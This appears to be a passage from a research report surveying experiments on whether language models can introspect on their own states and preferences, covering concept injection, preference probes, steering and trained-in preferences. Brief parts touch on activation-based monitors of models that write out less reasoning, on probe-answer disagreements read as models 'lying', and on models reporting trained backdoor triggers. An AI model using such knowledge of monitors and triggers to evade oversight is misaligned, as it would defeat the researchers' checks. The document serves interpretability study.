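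Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used steering in this way to test self-reports and called the technique *concept injection*. To get a direction for "bread", Lindsey asked the model to talk about bread, recorded its activations just before the reply, and subtracted the average for 100 other words. If v is the resulting list of numbers and h is the list of activations at a chosen layer and token, injection replaces h with

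h′ = h + αv

where α is the strength. If α is too small, the model usually doesn't react, and if it is too large, the model rambles about bread or writes nonsense.

### Asking whether the model meant to say a word

The experiment closest to the inserted turns of earlier sections has three steps:

1. The user shows the model a sentence, such as one about a ticking clock, and asks what word it thinks of.
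2. Lindsey inserts an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply.
3. The user asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident.

Claude Opus 4.1 normally called the inserted word an accident. It did so less often when Lindsey injected the matching concept at the tokens that came before the word in the sentence. In the published examples, the model also made up a reason why the word had come to mind. The text was the same with and without the injection.

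Lindsey used 50 pairs of sentences and words, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each reply disowned the inserted word. The longer version of the paper lists three conditions, in which Lindsey injected no concept, the matching concept, or a random other concept. The random concept tests whether any disturbance would have the same effect. In another control, Lindsey injected the matching concept during the user's follow-up question instead of during the sentence, and found no similar effect. The concept therefore had to be present before the inserted word, which is evidence against the idea that thinking about bread makes a model more likely to accept the word "bread".

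Lindsey plots the rates by layer and strength but gives no overall figure for the drop. In Opus 4.1, the drop was significant in a range of layers slightly past the middle of the model. Among the Claude models tested, which went back to the Claude 3 family, Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest drops, and many of the others showed smaller ones. But the comparison uses each model's largest drop at any layer and strength. With 50 trials and a true rate of 80%, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, so the lowest of several dozen measurements could easily be 10 points too low by chance. The small drops in the weaker models are therefore not strong evidence.

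To decide whether it meant to say "bread", a model could judge afresh how likely the word was as a reply to the sentence. Or it could look up its earlier prediction, because the activations just before a reply already contain information about what the model is likely to say. Lindsey calls this prediction an intention and thinks Opus 4.1 checks the inserted word against it.

If so, the same mechanism could help a model detect or reject an inserted preference. Suppose a model has a strong stored preference for poems and the experimenter inserts "code". The activations before the inserted word would still favour "poems", and the model could detect the mismatch. A nearly indifferent model would have little mismatch to detect.

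The experiment can't fully distinguish looking up an earlier prediction from judging afresh whether the word fits. Lindsey measured whether the model could still copy the sentence word for word, to check that the injection had not overwritten it. But a model could copy the sentence about the clock perfectly and still process it as related to bread. "Bread" would then seem a reasonable reply, and the model could conclude that it had meant the word without consulting any earlier intention. The result does show that the answer depends on more than the words in the transcript.

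### Removing the injection before the question

In another experiment, Lindsey told the model that a researcher would inject "thoughts" on half the trials, then asked whether it detected one. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the right concept in about 20% of trials. The publicly released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without injection. However, Lindsey kept injecting the concept while the model answered, so the injection could have affected the answer directly.

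In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model with public weights, while it processed the first user message and a fixed reply. They switched the injection off before asking the model whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message, then measured the probability that it would answer "yes".

With only a description of the set-up, the injection raised that probability from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added a document that explained how information from earlier tokens reaches later ones and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%. These figures are probabilities averaged over nine concepts, not shares of sampled answers.

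The abstract of *Latent Introspection* on the ICML website attributes the improvement to accurate information about introspection. The current version describes the text as a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. That description is safer, because the model did about as well when the prompt falsely said that the researcher had retrained its weights. The model did best, with 84% accuracy, when the question was only whether some concept seemed salient and the document was meaningless filler. Accuracy is the average of the probability of "yes" with an injection and the probability of "no" without one, so chance is 50%.

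The document also had very different effects on other models:

| Model | Accuracy without the document | Accuracy with the document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

Llama got worse mainly because it gave false alarms 97% of the time after reading the document. A text that makes one model more sensitive can make another answer "yes" on almost every trial, so an experimenter needs to include trials with no injection when testing each prompt.

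Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also applied the model's final scoring step to the activations at earlier layers. This technique, called the *logit lens*, shows roughly what the model would answer if the computation stopped there. In the Qwen 32B model, the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last few layers. They suggest that training may discourage models from claiming such abilities, but didn't test this. Whatever the cause, a final answer of "no" is weak evidence that the injection left no usable trace.

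### Sensing an anomaly without its content

For studying preferences, identifying an injected concept is more useful than detecting that something is unusual. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested this by asking the Qwen 32B model to pick the injected concept from a numbered list. They shuffled the list between trials so that making the word "love" more likely would not by itself lead the model to the right number. In the condition with the document, layer 62 gave the right number for "programming" 99.7% of the time, but for "bread" only 0.2% of the time. "Programming" made up 43% of answers across all nine concepts, so part of its high score reflects a bias toward that answer. Overall, the answers carried 1.05 bits of information about the injected concept, out of the 3.17 bits that perfect identification would give.

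Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models detect an anomaly without reliable access to its content. They repeated Lindsey's detection experiment with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported detecting an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of trials, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Neither model gave a false alarm, but there were only 30 trials without injection on Qwen and 50 on Llama. With 30 trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 10%.

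Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 75% of those guesses were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. The models seem to have defaulted to common, concrete words. If they had partial access to the injected concept, we would expect their wrong guesses to resemble it, such as "river" for "ocean".

Two further experiments on Qwen support this account. When the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected it about as often but, for injections at the later layers, mentioned the right concept much less often. Correct guesses also came later in the reply than wrong ones. With injection at layer 35, for example, the right word first appeared after about 43 words on average, while "apple" and other wrong guesses appeared after about 12. Both results suggest that the continuing injection gradually pushed the model towards the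 right word after it had already reported an anomaly.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that information about the concept persists in the cache. Lederman and Mahowald accept this but argue that a model can use the information without recognising it as injected, a limit that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also accept. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B relies on largely separate mechanisms, in different layers, to detect an injection and to identify the injected concept.

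A model might therefore detect that an inserted "code" was odd without having access to its preference for poems. This makes detecting inserted turns poor evidence that a model can report its preferences.

### Direct access or inference

Even a correct report of an anomaly might not come from direct access to the model's own state. Lederman and Mahowald tried to test this by injecting a concept into a model while asking it whether another model, shown in a transcript, had received an injection. The tested model had no evidence about the other one, so any increase in "yes" answers must be a side effect of its own injection.

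At many layers, the models said "yes" about the other model as often as about themselves. At some early layers they said it much more often about themselves, and an earlier version of the paper took this as evidence of direct access. But the question about the other model came with a much longer prompt. When Lederman and Mahowald asked the models about themselves in a similarly long prompt, detection at the early layers fell to about the same level as for the other model. When they instead shortened the prompt about the other model, the gap shrank but often remained. They write that they lost confidence in their earlier interpretation, so direct access is possible but unproven. An experiment on preferences that compares "you" with "another assistant" should keep the two prompts the same length and format.

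In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. When the only options were "injection" and "nothing", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often answered "injection". When the researchers added manipulation by text as a third option, neither model could reliably distinguish it from injection. The researchers conclude that the models' reports may reflect a general sensitivity to anything irregular.

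Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that a strange prompt also changes a model's activations. A model that confuses such a prompt with a direct change to its activations might have access to its unusual state without knowing what caused it. That seems right, but it also means that a correct "yes" is little evidence of whether the model can report a more specific state, such as a preference for poems.

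### Does the injection bias the answer?

Two studies checked whether injection makes a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Lindsey injected concepts while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater, and found no increase in "yes" answers. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' main condition, injection shifted responses to questions with obvious answers by less than 0.2 percentage points. On the detection question, random noise of the same size as the concept directions raised "yes" by an average of 0.24 points, compared with 21.1 for real concepts.

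Questions that resemble the detection question are a harder test. At one setting where Qwen3 235B often detected injections, in 29% of trials it also claimed to have hands it could feel, and in 16% it said that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than its detection rate at the same layer, so bias doesn't explain all the detections, but it could explain a good part of them.

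Macar and colleagues tested whether a simple bias towards "yes" could explain Gemma's reports of injected concepts. If an injection works by pushing the activations in a "yes" direction, reversing it should push them towards "no". They took pairs of concepts that Gemma detected well and injected the difference between the two in both directions. In 23.3% of the pairs, Gemma reported an injection both times, which a single "yes" direction can't explain.

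### Does the model read the change off its own output?

A model might also notice that it keeps mentioning bread and infer that something is wrong. To guard against this, Lindsey counted a detection only if the model reported the injection before or while naming the concept. The inserted-word experiment and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' design provide a stronger safeguard. All the text before the question is fixed and the injection ends before the question, so the model has no altered output to read.

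Researchers disagree about whether a model is introspecting when it infers its internal state from its own text. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the two. Their example is a model that estimates whether its own temperature setting is high or low. A high temperature makes a model's writing more erratic, so the model can infer the answer from what it has written. Song and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that another model or a person could draw the same conclusion from the same text. Lindsey agrees and requires that the causal link not pass through the model's output.

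The dispute applies to stated preferences. Suppose a stored preference for poems leads a model to write a poem, and the model later reads the poem and says that it likes poems. The statement is accurate, and the preference caused it, so it meets Comșa and Shanahan's definition. But the model might have said the same if an experimenter had inserted the poem into the transcript. Contextual self-inference can therefore produce accurate reports of a stored preference as long as nobody tampers with the transcript, so accuracy alone can't distinguish the two hypotheses.

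### The same experiment with a preference

The results for intended words and injected concepts rule out the strongest version of the transcript theory, in which a model's statements about itself depend only on the words it can read. They don't show how much a typical statement of preference depends on anything beyond those words. "Did you mean to say that?" is a question about authorship, and a model could answer it correctly without having any preferences. An injected concept is also a temporary state, unlike a stored preference. Lindsey lists preferences as a possible extension of the method, and Lederman and Mahowald warn that other mechanisms may matter more for self-knowledge of preferences.

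For poems and code, the experiment needs a model with public weights and could run as follows:

1. In fresh contexts, record the activations just before the model makes a choice. Average them over choices where it clearly favours a poetry task, do the same for coding tasks, and subtract one average from the other. Use neutral labels such as A and B in both orders, so that the direction doesn't just represent the word "poems".
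2. Check on new tasks that injecting this direction during a choice makes the model more likely to pick poetry.
3. Start a conversation in which the user offers a choice. Insert a reply that picks poems, a reply that picks code, or a neutral reply.
4. Inject the direction, or its reverse, only at the tokens of the user's offer. Then switch it off.
5. Ask for a new choice that depends on the same preference but needs different words, and read the log-odds of the poetry option.

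Let e be +1 for an inserted "poems" and −1 for "code", as before, and let d be +1 for the poetry direction and −1 for its reverse. If the effects add,

L = s + c·e + k·d

where k is the effect of the injection. If the model relies only on the words, k should be zero.

A non-zero k could arise in two ways. The injected lean might carry over to the new choice directly. Or the model might give more weight to the inserted reply when its earlier activations agree with it, as Opus 4.1 seemed to do with "bread". With only the "poems" and "code" replies, these two effects look exactly the same, because both raise the log-odds of poetry whenever the injection favours poetry. The neutral reply separates them, since it contains no choice that the model could accept or disown. These log-odds are invented:

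| Inserted reply | Poetry direction injected | Reverse direction injected |
|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Code | −0.1 | −1.5 |
| Neutral | 0.5 | −0.1 |

Half the difference between the columns is 0.7 in the first two rows and 0.3 in the last. The injected lean therefore contributes 0.3, and its agreement with the inserted reply contributes the other 0.4. The 0.4 would suggest that the model treats its own turns as better evidence of its preferences when they match its earlier state. That would still be contextual self-inference, but with an internal check on whether the model wrote the turn.

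The 0.3 result needs more controls, because the injection might only have made the topic of poetry more active in the model. The experimenter should repeat the test with a direction for the topic of poetry, built from texts that mention poems without preferring them, and with random directions of the same size. In a separate branch, the experimenter can ask the model to predict what another assistant would choose. If the injection changes that prediction as much as the model's own choice, the injection probably isn't acting as information about the model itself. Asking the model to copy the user's offer would show whether it still reads the text correctly.

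The analysis should also report how many replies were incoherent. Lederman and Mahowald calculated detection rates only from coherent replies, and their criteria allowed settings where as few as 5% were coherent. A rate based on such a small share may not represent the other replies.

Even a clear result would show only that, with the text fixed, a stated preference can follow a lean that the experimenter created. To find out whether this normally happens with the model's own leans, the experimenter also has to measure them, for example with a probe, and compare them with what the model says.

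## Comparing stated attitudes with internal measurements

A *probe* is a simple formula, fitted to examples, that estimates some property from a model's activations. An experimenter can use one to measure how much the model favours a task without relying on the model's answer.

### Building a preference probe

The procedure combines two pieces of work. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, turned models' choices into scores and fitted probes to them. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, did the same for tasks a chat assistant might perform, and tested the probes much more thoroughly. The steps are:

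1. In fresh contexts, offer the model many pairs of tasks, vary the order, and record which one it picks.
2. Find the set of scores, one per task, that best explains the choices.
3. Show the model each task on its own and record its activations at the end of the user's turn.
4. Fit a formula that predicts the scores from the activations, using only some of the tasks.
5. Test the formula on the remaining tasks, and on whole topics left out of the fitting.
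6. Add the probe's direction to the activations and see whether the model's choices follow.

For step 2, Mazeika and colleagues assume that the model's liking for option x varies around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability that it picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1.0 and 0.4 and both variances are 0.5, the model picks x 73% of the time. Only differences between scores matter, so a score of 1.0 has no meaning by itself.

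Such scores are useful only if the choices are reasonably consistent. Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes were circular, meaning that the model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

The formula in step 4 is usually linear: score = w·h + b, where h is the list of activations and w is the fitted direction. In Mazeika and colleagues' tests, these probes predicted choices better in larger models and approached the accuracy of the scores fitted directly to the choices.

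Gilg and colleagues studied Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B using 6,000 tasks, including real user requests, mathematics problems and harmful requests. On tasks not used to train the probe, its predictions correlated with the model's scores at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When they left each of 14 topics out of the training data in turn and tested the probe on the missing topic, the correlations were 0.83 for Gemma and 0.87 for Qwen.

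### Topic, wording and the expected answer

A probe could correlate highly with the scores just by recognising topics, since most assistants would choose writing a story over helping with bribery. Testing on unseen topics makes this less likely. Gilg and colleagues also fitted the same kind of formula to the output of a text-embedding model, which represents what a text is about but plays no part in the tested model's choices. The probes predicted the scores better than this baseline did, and the gap was wider on unseen topics. But the embedding separated harmful from benign requests better than the probe did at the end of the user's turn, so a probe could succeed on that test without detecting a preference.

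A stronger test keeps the task the same and changes the preference. Gilg and colleagues gave the model a ten-sentence biography and changed only one sentence, for example from being fascinated by talks on AI to finding them painfully dull. They compared how much the change raised the probe's score for each of 50 tasks. The task that matched the sentence had the largest increase in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. The task's wording was the same in both versions, so it can't explain the change in score.

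A probe may also track the answer that the conversation calls for. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes/no questions. They told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two reversed answers. The model's accuracy on general questions fell from 99% to 12%, and the probe's readings reversed too. They suspected that the probe had learned to recognise the expected answer, which in ordinary conversations is usually the true one. For later experiments, they trained the probe on both ordinary and opposite-day conversations.

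A preference probe needs a similar precaution. Its training data could include conversations where the user tells the model to pick the task it likes less, so that the expected answer and the preferred task differ. Gilg and colleagues trained their probe only on choices between tasks, but it also separated true statements from false ones, by 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and 1.3 on Qwen. They think this suggests that the probe's direction represents something broader, such as good versus bad. A high score might therefore mean only that a reply is correct or suits the conversation. It is safer to read the probe at the description of a new task, before the model has answered.

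### Steering the choice

Steering tests whether the direction can influence choices. For 150 pairs of tasks, Gilg and colleagues added the direction to the activations at one task's words and subtracted it at the other's. Gemma chose the steered task about 1% of the time at the most negative strength and 99% at the most positive. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The researchers chose the range of strengths after seeing the results, so the exact endpoints are exploratory, but the effect is too large for that choice to explain.

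When Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma along this direction during open-ended conversations, its stated willingness to do a task also changed, going from 0 to 12 on a scale of 1 to 10. Both answers are outside the scale, which suggests that steering this strong distorts more than the preference.

Steering might also work by making a task more noticeable, and Gilg and colleagues don't rule this out. An experimenter could check by asking the model which of the two tasks it would rather skip. If the direction represents liking, steering towards a task should make the model less likely to name it as the one to skip. If the direction only draws attention to the task, the model should become more likely to name it both when asked which task it would rather do and when asked which it would rather skip.

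The same method produced no comparable effect on Qwen, even though Qwen's probe had made more accurate predictions. The best direction for reading a property may not be the best one for changing it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) cites earlier work in which the difference between two groups' average activations steered a model better than a trained probe did. On Gemma, steering worked best at layer 23, while the probe generalised best at layer 32. So when steering fails, the model may still use the information that the probe reads. An experimenter should try the difference in averages and several layers before concluding that it doesn't.

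### A probe reading also depends on context

A model's activations depend on both its weights and the context, so a probe reading can change whenever the context does. The biography test relies on this effect, and in it one sentence in the prompt changed a task's score while the weights stayed the same.

Gilg and colleagues found a larger change when they told Gemma to play a cruel character. They inserted replies that fulfilled harmful or benign requests and read the probe at the end of each reply. Harmful replies scored 4.52 points lower than benign ones with no character, but 1.15 points higher with the cruel character. The text-embedding baseline still scored harmful replies lower. The reversal didn't occur on Qwen, or when the researchers read the probe at the end of the user's turn, where the gap only shrank.

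The probe was trained on the default assistant, but its predictions also correlated with the cruel character's preference scores, at 0.24. The assistant's own scores correlated with the character's at −0.15. The probe therefore seems to measure how favourably the model rates a task in its current role, which is different from a disposition that persists across roles.

A reading taken in a fresh context is a better estimate of s, the stored lean, than one taken later in a conversation, because the later reading also includes whatever the conversation has added. The fresh reading still has the same problems as any other baseline.

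Further training can also make a probe useless. When Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen into a sadistic character, the original probe's readings had a correlation of −0.10 with the new model's preferences. A probe trained on the new model did moderately well, with a correlation of 0.71. Probes transferred better on Llama 3.1 8B, where one trained on the ordinary model gave some information about all eleven fine-tuned characters. An experimenter who changes the weights should therefore retrain the probe before concluding that a preference has disappeared.

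### Editing the history and measuring both

To compare the stated attitude with the internal measurement, the experimenter can edit the conversation and see which of them moves:

1. Train and test the probe in fresh contexts, then keep it fixed. Leave poetry and coding tasks out of the training.
2. Use fresh-context choices to convert differences in probe score into log-odds, so that both measures have the same units.
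3. Insert a reply that picks poems in one copy of a conversation and code in another, with a neutral reply in a third.
4. Ask the model for a new choice between a poetry task and a coding task, and read the log-odds.
5. In separate branches of the same conversations, present each new task alone and read its probe score.
6. Repeat everything with the inserted reply credited to another assistant.

If both the stated attitude and the internal measurement change, the edited history has probably changed how the model rates the tasks, not just the words it uses to answer. This makes pure copying and purely verbal compliance less likely. Contextual self-inference fits this result, but so do a general context effect and inference from a persona, because each can change the activations. Step 6 is needed to separate self-inference from a general context effect.

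If the model's stated preference changes but the probe reading doesn't, the model may still favour the original task and be answering to please the user or to stay consistent. Or it may have inferred from the transcript that it prefers code, without coming to rate coding tasks more highly. That would still be contextual self-inference. So an unchanged probe reading is evidence that the rating hasn't changed, but it doesn't show that the model used that rating when it answered.

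A probe's score may also stay the same because the probe can't detect this kind of change. The experimenter should therefore include a condition where the score is expected to change, such as Gilg and colleagues' instruction "you adore cheese." Across such instructions, changes in probe score correlated at about 0.95 with changes in choices for the tasks concerned. If an instruction to love coding changes the score and an inserted choice of code doesn't, the missing effect is much less likely to be due to an insensitive probe.

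If only the probe's reading changes, the stated answer may already have been close to its maximum or minimum. A rise in log-odds from 5 to 6 changes a percentage only from 99.3% to 99.8%, so the experimenter should check the log-odds before concluding that the answer stayed the same. The probe could also be responding to the topic of the inserted reply, which the experimenter can test with a reply that mentions code without choosing it. Later layers might also suppress a change that is present in earlier ones, as seemed to happen with the concepts that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected.

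Partial movement is likelier than any of these clean results. The numbers in the next table are invented.

| Inserted reply | Log-odds of choosing the poetry task | Log-odds predicted from the probe |
|---|---|---|
| "Poems", as the model's own | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| "Code", as the model's own | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| "Poems", credited to another assistant | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| "Code", credited to another assistant | −0.4 | −0.1 |

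Half the difference between the first two rows is 1.4 for the choice and 0.5 for the probe. For the last two rows, it is 0.8 and 0.5. Presenting the reply as the model's own therefore adds 0.6 to the reply's effect on the choice and nothing to its effect on the probe. In this example, reading the reply changes how the model rates the tasks regardless of who wrote it, and authorship affects only the choice. If authorship had also changed the probe reading, that would be better evidence that the model's apparent past choice had changed its rating of new tasks.

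### What happened with beliefs

Lampinen and colleagues ran the closest existing experiment, though it used factual questions rather than questions about preferences. They replayed two conversations to Gemma 3 27B as if it had taken part in them. In one, a model discussed its own consciousness, and in the other, a model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god.

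The share of chakra questions that Gemma answered correctly fell from 78% to 0%. On the consciousness questions, it fell from 86% to 36%, counting denials of consciousness as correct. The probe's readings for both sets of questions also reversed, even though Lampinen and colleagues had trained the probe to withstand opposite day. On general science questions, accuracy was still 95% and the readings were roughly unchanged, so the conversations had not simply broken the probe.

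Lampinen and colleagues also held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's side almost the same, and saw a similar reversal. In a script where two models argued for and against being conscious, the readings swung back and forth with the side Gemma was playing. The researchers conclude that Gemma was adapting to a role, which is persona inference in this report's terms.

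Science-fiction stories had much less effect than the conversations, even when a model named Gemma became conscious in one of them. The stories also appeared in the assistant's turn, so placement alone can't explain the difference. The assistant spoke for itself in the conversations but was openly writing fiction in the stories, which probably matters. This difference in effect counts against the simplest version of a general context effect, although the texts also differed in content. The experiment never attributed the conversations to another assistant, so it can't separate persona inference from self-inference.

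The direction may also change meaning during a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues steered Gemma with a direction that made "yes" answers more likely in an empty context. After the chakra conversation, the same direction made "yes" less likely on the chakra questions, though it still worked roughly as expected after the consciousness conversation. An experimenter who sees a preference probe reverse should therefore repeat the steering test inside the edited conversation. If adding the direction to a task still makes the model choose that task more often, the reading probably still means what it did at the start. Checking only unrelated tasks isn't enough, because the general science readings stayed normal while the chakra readings reversed.

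### When the answer and the probe disagree

When a probe and a model's answer disagree, the probe does not necessarily reveal the model's real attitude, and the answer does not necessarily hide it. Researchers debated the same question about truthfulness several years ago, after finding that probes were often more accurate than models' answers. Some concluded that models "lie". Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined the disagreements in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two models that are now very old.

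| Set of questions | GPT-J's answers correct | Probe on GPT-J correct |
|---|---|---|
| General yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| School science (SciQ) | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| True or false claims (CREAK) | 50.4% | 71.0% |

Most of the disagreements occurred when the answer, the probe or both were uncertain. Confident contradictions were rare except on the true-or-false claims, where the probe also made many errors. On some questions the answer was more reliable than the probe, and combining the two improved on the probe alone in four of six comparisons. Liu and colleagues concluded that the answer and the probe mostly reflect different ways of reaching an answer, not a hidden intention to say something false.

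The probe also did better partly because it had learned from many labelled examples, while the model answered without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on such examples, its answers beat the probe on two of the three sets. A preference probe has the same advantage, because it learns from thousands of the model's choices. If it predicts the next choice better than a single stated preference does, that may only be because it uses more data. Averaging the stated preference over many wordings would make the comparison fairer.

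Near-ties can also make separate measures look related. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) trained two probes on Mistral 7B, one for duty-based ethics and one for judging by consequences. The model's choices were less consistent when the probes disagreed more strongly, with a correlation of 0.36. But hard dilemmas could cause both the disagreement and the inconsistency, and the analysis didn't control for difficulty. With poems and code, the experimenter should compare disagreements only among pairs with a similar baseline preference.

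### Token probabilities and stated answers

Token probabilities are easier to get than activations, and they can also disagree with what a model says. Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, asked models to rate health claims on a seven-point scale and state their confidence, C, from 0 to 1. They compared C with how concentrated the probabilities of the seven answers were:

gap = C − (1 − H)

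H is the entropy of the seven probabilities, scaled so that 0 means all the probability is on one answer and 1 means it is spread evenly across all seven. If a model's stated confidence is 0.95 but its probability is split equally between two answers, H is 0.36 and the gap between stated confidence and 1 − H is 0.31.

Qi and Lerman then presented counter-arguments that varied in the authority of their source and the quality of their evidence. For Qwen 3.5 9B, a larger gap was associated with a larger change of stance, but the correlation was only 0.18. For Llama 3.3 70B, the change had no detectable relationship with the gap, but it correlated with the size of the entropy shift at 0.19. Each correlation accounts for less than 4% of the variation, and the data come from only 12 claims, so neither the gap nor the entropy shift is a good substitute for measuring the preference directly. Entropy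 is also calculated from the model's output probabilities, so it would shift even if only the stated stance changed, and it can't replace a probe in the comparison above.

The format of the question also matters. *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?* (2024) rewrites multiple-choice questions as text to complete and compares models' stated answers with their "revealed beliefs". To test preferences this way, the experimenter could write "The assistant was free to choose between a sonnet and a bug and began work on the" and compare the probabilities of "sonnet" and "bug" as the next word. This avoids asking the model to describe itself, but it also turns the assistant into a character in a story, so a different answer might reflect persona inference rather than a more accurate measurement.

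### How far researchers trust internal readings

Anthropic's interpretability team is relying more on activations as models write down less of their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

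Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one such tool, which translates a model's activations into text. If it described a model as liking poems, researchers would need to test that description as they would a probe score, by checking whether it predicts choices on unseen tasks, changes when only the topic changes, and stays the same when the conversation history is edited. All these tests compare one measurement with another, because nobody knows independently what an ordinary model prefers. Researchers can check the measurements more reliably on a model they have trained to have a particular preference.

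## Training in a known preference and asking about it

Researchers who train a preference into a model can check the model's report against it. If they ask about the preference in a fresh context, the model has no earlier behaviour to infer it from. In the formula L = s + c·e, the researchers have set s, and e is 0.

The training examples should contain choices but never name the preference, or the model could repeat what it read. Picking the preference at random also helps, because a model could guess a typical one from common sense.

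### Reporting random decision weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each character had a random weight from −100 to 100 for each attribute and picked the option with the higher score

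U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅

where x₁ to x₅ are the option's attribute values on a common scale. The models trained on 50 choices per character and never saw the weights.

Plunkett and colleagues then had the models make new choices and estimated the weights they were using. The estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had worked. In separate contexts, they asked each model to imagine making a choice for the character and to state how heavily it weighed each attribute, without giving the choice. The reported weights correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 and 0.50. Reports from the untrained models correlated with those same estimated weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the result.

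The trained models' reports therefore contained information that was not in the conversation. But a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only 29% of the variation in the weights. The models also answered as Macbeth or Thor, and knowing what Macbeth likes may be closer to knowing a fact about a character than to reporting a preference. To study the assistant's own preferences, an experimenter should train on choices the model makes as the assistant.

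A second round of training, on correct reports for half the characters, raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. With 100 new characters, for whom the models had no trained preferences, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The result for new characters is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because common sense could guide both the choices and the reports.

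*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen3 models and found that a model can acquire a preference long before it can report it accurately. Early in training, the 32-billion-parameter model's choices already matched the intended weights well (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports matched its choices poorly (0.25). Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller models learned to choose about as well but never to report accurately, and the 4B and 8B models' reports were even negatively correlated with their choices.

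Where the model stores the preference seems to affect how accurately it reports it. When Atkinson and colleagues trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in the 14B model, its reports became much more accurate than when they trained every layer. Training only later layers left the reports useless or worse. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can put a preference into words only if it stores the preference in layers early enough for its existing language mechanisms to use it.

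A wrong report in a fresh context is therefore weak evidence that a model has no stored preference, so the baseline should include real choices as well as questions about preferences.

The 32B model's reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training if it could reason before answering, although this result comes from a single training run. The model may have made a few trial choices in its reasoning and inferred its weights from them, a kind of self-inference within a single reply that would produce accurate reports. Experimenters can rule this out by turning reasoning off.

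### Describing a trained habit

Betley, Bao and colleagues had already trained broader habits into models in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). In one experiment, they trained a model to always take the risky option, or always the safe one, using examples that didn't label the options as risky or safe. When the model was later asked about itself, its answers often identified the habit correctly. They trained other models to write insecure code, or to steer the user into saying a particular word.

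In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated these experiments on open-weight models. They trained only a very small *adapter*, a set of extra weights added to one layer while the original weights stay fixed. When asked directly about the trained habit, such as whether they prefer risk or safety, the models described it correctly in 100% of answers for risky choices, 85% for insecure code, and 66% and 56% for two versions of the word game.

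In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B on the risk task and found that the adapter added nearly the same direction to the activations regardless of the text. In the model trained to play safe, that direction favoured words such as "cautious" and "lowering". Adding a single direction to the original model changed its self-description about as much as the adapter did. Training had apparently strengthened something like the general concept of caution, which affected both the choices and the self-description.

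If so, the model might describe anyone as more cautious, so the experimenter should also ask it whether another assistant or a typical investor prefers risk.

Betley and colleagues trained models to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and found that the models could report having such a trigger. Wang, Engels and colleagues did not replicate this finding on Gemma. Their model followed the trigger almost perfectly in new examples but did worse than the untrained model when asked about it.

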